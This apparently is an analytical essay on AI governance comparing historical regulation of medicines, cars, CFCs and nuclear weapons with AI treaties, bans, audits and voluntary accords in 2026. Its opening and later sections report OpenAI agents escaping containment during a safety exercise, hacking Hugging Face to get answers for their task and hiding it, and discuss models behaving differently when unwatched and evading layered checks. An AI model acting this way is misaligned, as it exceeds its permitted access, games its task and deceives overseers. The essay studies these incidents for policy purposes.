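A 2026 incident is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual trust, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks independently) gained access that nobody had decided to trust them with. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. But people discovered the attack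 and could learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Some critics accept the comparison with earlier technologies but find it alarming. Farming produced more food, yet for thousands of years farmers were often shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. Industrialisation eventually made people richer, but in the mid-nineteenth century it also raised death rates in crowded British cities, especially among children. In both cases some benefits came early and much of the harm followed. This does not always happen, since vaccines and refrigerators helped almost at once, and critics cannot establish how common it is by choosing a few great upheavals.

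Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this criticism. They themselves cite the harsh conditions of early factories, and they expect AI to increase inequality and weaken the free press unless governments act. The critics' examples show that an ordinary technology can do enormous damage, but they don't show that stopping it would have been wise.

The history of medicines fits their view less well. They cite the FDA's control of medical devices as one reason why risky uses of AI spread slowly. But the FDA can hold up an unsafe product because of laws like that of 1938, which was a drastic intervention when Congress passed it. So the slow, orderly adoption they predict depends partly on decisive acts from the past. They could reply that the 1938 clause fits their advice that regulators concentrate on what companies sell rather than what they invent. But the clause also required clearance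 before sale, and they consider such checks poorly suited to AI because its risks are so hard to foresee before people use it.

### A treaty against superintelligence

A treaty would also be a decisive move, but governments would make it openly and by agreement. MIRI itself now proposes one. In 2022 Bensinger thought it impossible to hold AGI back for long with existing technology, for example by banning advanced chips worldwide outside one central project. By 2025 MIRI's researchers were drafting an agreement with much the same aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the details and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

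The United States and China would sign first and then bring in other countries. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. Developers would need permission and inspectors for any run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies were already exceeding the limit when MIRI proposed it. Companies could keep using existing models.

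To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that inspectors could track new chips because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

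The draft also restricts research, though its designers say they would rather not. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Without limits on research, inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how to check that nobody is doing restricted research, but leaves open which research to restrict. Scher and colleagues rely on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the necessary skills. That small number will help inspectors less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

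They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They do not think better defences would be enough either, because a biological attack, for instance, may be far cheaper than protection against it. They admit that their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI and create powers that governments could abuse, but reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have much more power to abuse.

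Narayanan and Kapoor object that limits of this kind are not enforceable, since the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also worry that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the limits would leave a few companies in control of most of it. A flaw in one popular model could then affect everyone who used it, as a single computer worm once spread through many machines running Windows.

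The draft's rules have another weakness. Members can ask for an inspection at short notice, but the agreement's council has to approve it unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Both would still have their spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But in 1946 the Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan's removal of the veto over punishment, so a draft without a veto would probably get no further than that plan did.

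The most common objection is that governments do not want such a treaty, and its designers agree that governments do not want it yet. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis. It suggests starting with small steps, such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The drug bill waiting in Congress in 1937 is good evidence for having a text ready. The Montreal Protocol supports the gradual approach, and MIRI's draft would set up a technical body that could tighten the limits between conferences.

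The nuclear treaties that much of the draft is modelled on provide less support. Most countries that gave up the bomb had decided to do so before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and arsenals shrank mainly after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. A treaty on superintelligence would likewise probably come after leaders in Washington and Beijing had decided they didn't want to build it. The treaty could then help each side trust the other, but its supporters hope it would do more than that.

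### A ban in one country

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose to start with national law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, and it has not become law. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. The government would also have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere. According to MeriTalk, the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

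The bill's definition is a problem because many existing systems arguably meet it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than MIRI's.

Other countries could also continue developing AI despite a national ban. The American ban on CFC sprays in 1978 had the same limitation, but it gained time and showed that people could live without the product. Whether an AI ban would do as much depends on how far ahead American companies are, since a six-month delay would help far less than a ten-year one.

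Supporters also disagree about how to win such a law. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks campaigners need allies who care about jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that any law won by such a coalition would leave out the danger of extinction. Even Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have turned to the public. They met Sanders in February 2026, and the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

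The historical cases contain evidence for both McCoy and Leicht. Public anger over thalidomide helped Estes Kefauver pass a rule requiring evidence that medicines work. But the campaign against nuclear tests shrank after the 1963 treaty dealt with fallout, even though testing continued underground. A campaign about one harm can help pass another measure if someone has already written that measure into the bill.

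### What each position asks people to do

Some of these writers address only certain kinds of reader, so part of the advice in the table follows from their arguments rather than from explicit recommendations.

| Position | Researcher | Company employee | Campaigner | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act (Yudkowsky, 2022) | Learn to align an AI strong enough for one huge task, and publish less that speeds up AGI | Keep a careful project ahead of careless ones | Speak openly about unpopular options | Slow the field down to buy time |
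| Pivotal process (Critch) | Produce evidence that outsiders can check | Refuse to plan attacks on rivals, and show outsiders what new systems can do | Build support for rules that companies can accept | Keep any emergency power to shut down AI in public hands |
| Steering and layers (Kulveit, Crawford, Hendrycks) | Strengthen whichever protection is weakest | Improve testing, monitoring and everyday habits | Press for standards and better incentives | Add and update many separate rules |
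| Ordinary technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Study how people really use and misuse AI | Keep people in control and report failures | Defend workers, the press and open access to AI | Prepare for shocks and require companies to disclose incidents |
| Ban or treaty (MIRI, Sanders and Casar) | Work out how to verify a ban, and stop work that leads to superintelligence | Report secret violations | Create political demand before a crisis | Track chips and open talks with other governments |

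The advice overlaps more than the arguments do. Scher and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor both want to protect whistleblowers, recruit more technical experts into government and increase international cooperation on AI. An official undecided between them could start on all three immediately. Critch's advice to show new capabilities to outsiders would help with any of these plans, except perhaps one that depended on keeping the capability secret.

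The plans conflict most directly over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them because they increase competition and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. MIRI thinks that would be too late, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

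## How far do the four cases apply to AI?

Anyone who uses the history of medicines, cars, CFCs or nuclear weapons to argue for an AI policy assumes that AI resembles the older technology in the ways that matter. Scholars have examined this assumption most closely in the nuclear case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then searched the references of the works that qualified. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or did not study a nuclear case closely.

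Scholars who think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useless are unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from the comparison. The 43 works in the review are therefore good evidence of how people use nuclear history, but not of how often its lessons are right.

Many of the lessons are warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect countries that are behind in AI to reject any deal that would keep them behind. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrecy won't give them enough time to finish it before rivals catch up.

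Several writers have considered an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most doubt that a close copy would work, because software is harder to inspect than uranium and private companies lead AI development. Baker, one of the more hopeful, thinks inspection could become manageable if it focuses on chips.

Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is useful even where the two technologies differ, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but if both similarities and differences count as lessons, a comparison with almost anything would seem to teach something. A difference is informative only if we know why the original policy worked.

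*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with four technologies and matches them to different ways AI might develop. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment, Vermeer thinks nuclear controls are a useful model. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to industry and technical bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is a better guide.

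In the mid-1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments because they worried that modified microbes might cause cancer. Everyone seems to have observed the pause, and in 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume safely. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese rules, and colleagues who had known about the work had not stopped it. Vermeer argues that restraint worked in the 1970s because the group was small and agreed on a few technical risks, and failed later because the group was larger, had more money at stake and disagreed about ethics. The AI field in 2026 looks much more like the later group. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

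Vermeer's warning comes from the history of encryption. The American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it could not contain freely available software, and its controls faced legal challenges on free-speech grounds. Advanced AI now shares features with both nuclear weapons and encryption. Training a leading model takes enormous resources and specialised chips, but copying a released model takes few resources.

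### Few producers, many copies

The number of producers was one of five conditions that seemed to matter in the earlier cases. On this measure, AI only partly resembles the CFC industry. Six companies signed the main American safety agreement of 2026, and the supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer, but anyone can download open-weight models, whereas making CFCs required a factory. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Neither Amazon nor Moonshot, which makes Kimi, signed the agreement.

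If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments may have only about three months before anyone can download something comparable. The true figure will vary, because general benchmark scores are only a rough guide to any particular ability. Trailing developers also learn from the leaders, and might slow down if the leaders did. Even so, a rule that bound only the leading developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months at most.

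Chip makers are therefore a better target for a decisive move, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. Hatz reports two weaknesses that Sastry and colleagues pointed out in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and nuclear technology has no real equivalent of releasing a trained model. Controls on new chips would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

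### Decades in the old cases, months in AI

In the older cases, people had decades to correct their mistakes. Congress first required evidence that medicines were safe, and 24 years later it required proof that they worked. Most American states began requiring people to wear seat belts about twenty years after the 1966 safety law. Ozone protection moved faster, but the treaty still came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and the richer countries took another nine years to end CFC production. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took over a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority.

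AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about this. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

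The ozone treaty's panels review their evidence every four years. If METR is right, AI reviewed on that schedule would advance as much between reviews as it once did in eight years. METR's estimate depends on the companies' internal data, and the pace may not last. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says progress could slow down as well as speed up, but it also warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

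Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, which would leave more time. That may be true of hospitals and courts, but criminals can use AI to break into computer systems before those institutions adopt it.

### Feedback from small harms

AI provides plenty of early warnings. In November 2026 somebody attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attacker had used AI tools. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that within days he had ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. Lindblom's case for small steps depends on this kind of quick feedback.

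But managers can ignore warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

People can also draw the wrong lesson about larger harms from small ones, as they did with leaded petrol after the factory poisonings. An attack on a ministry is a good reason to improve computer security, but it provides little evidence about whether much more capable models will follow instructions. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). It added that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe.

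The evidence is still better than it was for leaded petrol. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, so researchers have at least one real failure of control to study. Nobody knows whether failures in today's models resemble the failures that stronger models would produce.

### Can people replace or withdraw AI?

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or clean circuit boards, and were happy to get them another way. Advanced AI is harder to replace because the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Older or more specialised models are good enough for many tasks, but a company that wants AI to do its research will usually want the most capable model available.

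Advanced AI has no good substitute today, but this may change. Eugenie Dugoua's evidence on CFCs suggests that most of the serious work on substitutes came after the treaty had created a market for them. So the current lack of a substitute is only weak evidence about what companies would invent if the law restricted advanced AI.

Some AI systems are easier to correct than cars were. A manufacturer that designed a safer steering column had to wait a decade or more for the old cars to leave the road. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user within hours. It loses that power if it publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. Vermeer says that governments, similarly, could not recover nuclear secrets once they had leaked. But a country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas someone with a stolen model needs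 only computers.

### Would the layers fail together?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed in September 2026, uses defence in depth. Its four layers are technical controls, an internal monitoring team, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

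Several layers of protection are much less useful if one flaw can defeat them all. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same model only 0.1 percent of the time. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that they share a flaw that makes them all fail, the chance that a dangerous model gets through rises to about 5.1 percent. A fourth check with the same flaw would hardly reduce this risk, but one that worked differently could reduce it a lot.

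The accord's layers could easily share such a flaw. If a company's tests fail to reveal that a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, the monitoring team will report that the model is safe. An auditor who relies on the same tests will agree, and the board will receive two reassuring reports. Stanislav Petrov's superiors, by contrast, could check the satellite warning against ground radar, which used different equipment.

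AI-assisted research adds another way for checks to fail together. The AI Security Institute notes that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. A fault could therefore pass from one model to its successor and to the AI that monitors the successor. Companies can reduce this danger by using monitors from different developers or by limiting what a model can physically reach. But a sufficiently capable AI might look for gaps between the precautions, which cars don't do, so we cannot learn from crash data how well independent precautions would work against such an AI.

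### Premarket approval for AI models

The 1938 drug clause is the obvious model for government checks on AI before release, and *Certified Safe* already proposed licensing AI in roughly this way. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the developer must run first.

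Carpenter and Ezell found several ways in which drug-style approval fits AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can retrain a model after approval, and users can connect it to new tools, so it is unclear what the regulator would be approving. Nobody can list all the harms an advanced model might cause, let alone work out how likely they are. A drug trial measures harm in the people who take the drug, but AI can also harm people who have never used it. Responsibility is also harder to assign if one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might overcome some of these problems.

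The history of medicines suggests that licensing AI need not wait until people know how to test it properly. The FDA did not define an adequate study in detail until 1970, but even a crude test in 1937 would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous. A licence for AI could at first require tests for a few known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and add others later.

Timing is a more serious problem. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked another company during an exercise, so a rule about sales would not have stopped them. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would have to act before a company uses a model internally, or even before training, when it would have much less evidence to go on.

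The nearest American equivalent is voluntary. Under the scheme described in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market until Merrell answered her questions, but a government tester has no such power under a voluntary scheme.

### Outside auditors

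Audits need less state power than licences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check a developer's safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how the company trains its models. It ranks audits in four levels by how much confidence they justify. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

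Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore want automatic monitoring between full audits, and a new review after every major release or serious incident.

Auditors also depend on their clients for money. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors that the White House accord requires. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and might benefit from stricter standards for auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a supervisory body like the one the United States created for company auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Those scandals also show that audits can fail, since the companies involved had auditors.

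### Commitments in December 2026

The accord is only a page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

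Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. All six could therefore meet the first deadline without making any model safer. A better test of whether modest, voluntary efforts are enough will be whether an auditor's findings ever lead a company to delay or change a profitable model. This is possible, since carmakers made many improvements before the government formally proposed to require them, although they also expected a law.

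An earlier set of American promises did not last. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called such commitments a "bridge to government action". An executive order then required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The 1938 drug clause was much more durable because only Congress could repeal it. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", but too vaguely to commit anyone to writing them.

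The United States and China have agreed on even less in writing. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. In September the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either country builds.

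Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement will come before the main powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The Shenzhen statements are too brief to show whether those powers now agree on this.

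Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Under the proposal, people must keep control of AI, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

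The ozone treaty worked largely because members could tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. The table compares the treaty with the current AI measures and with the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

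| Measure | Binding? | How it could become stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Members can vote for earlier deadlines, which bind all of them |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | The Commission can lower the threshold |
| White House accord | No | Each company has to agree, unless Congress passes a law |
| US testing before release | No | Officials can propose new terms but cannot compel a company to accept them |
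| US–China guardrails | No published text | No procedure |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Depends on the text, and the announcement mentions no procedure |

The Manchester Compact would be the easiest of the new international measures to improve, because governments have not yet written it. They could require regular scientific reviews and decide in advance how to update the standards. But the G20 normally works by consensus and cannot force its members to comply. The accord can also become stricter, since the December meeting in Washington turned undated promises into a timetable. That can happen only while the companies and the administration both want it.

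### What a sceptic of analogies would say

A sceptic could accept all the history and still argue that we can learn little about AI from it. People choose past cases knowing how they ended, and there are enough cases to supply a precedent for almost any policy. Each case also happened only once. Vermeer quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas, who wrote that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". AI also differs from the older technologies, none of which could help to design its own successor.

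This is a good reason not to use the four cases to forecast what will happen with AI, but a weaker reason to ignore them. Röhrlich distrusts simple analogies but uses nuclear history to correct some of the supposed contrasts with AI, such as the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Röhrlich argues that governments had to negotiate that line, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreements about where it lay. Governments also tended to adopt the controls they could agree on, even when others would have been harder to evade.

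A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. The Soviet Union resisted extensive inspections for decades but accepted them in 1987, which disproves the claim that hostile powers never let inspectors in. Anyone who calls AI inspections impossible therefore needs an argument specific to AI, although the Soviet case does not make it likely that China or the United States will open its AI laboratories.

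Other parts of the comparison do not depend on history. Checks that share a flaw can fail together, whether they protect against a false missile warning or a dangerous model. If any one developer can cause a catastrophe, overall safety depends on the most careless one, even if no earlier technology worked that way. To find out whether a single AI developer could cause one, researchers have to study what the models can do and how easily others can copy them.
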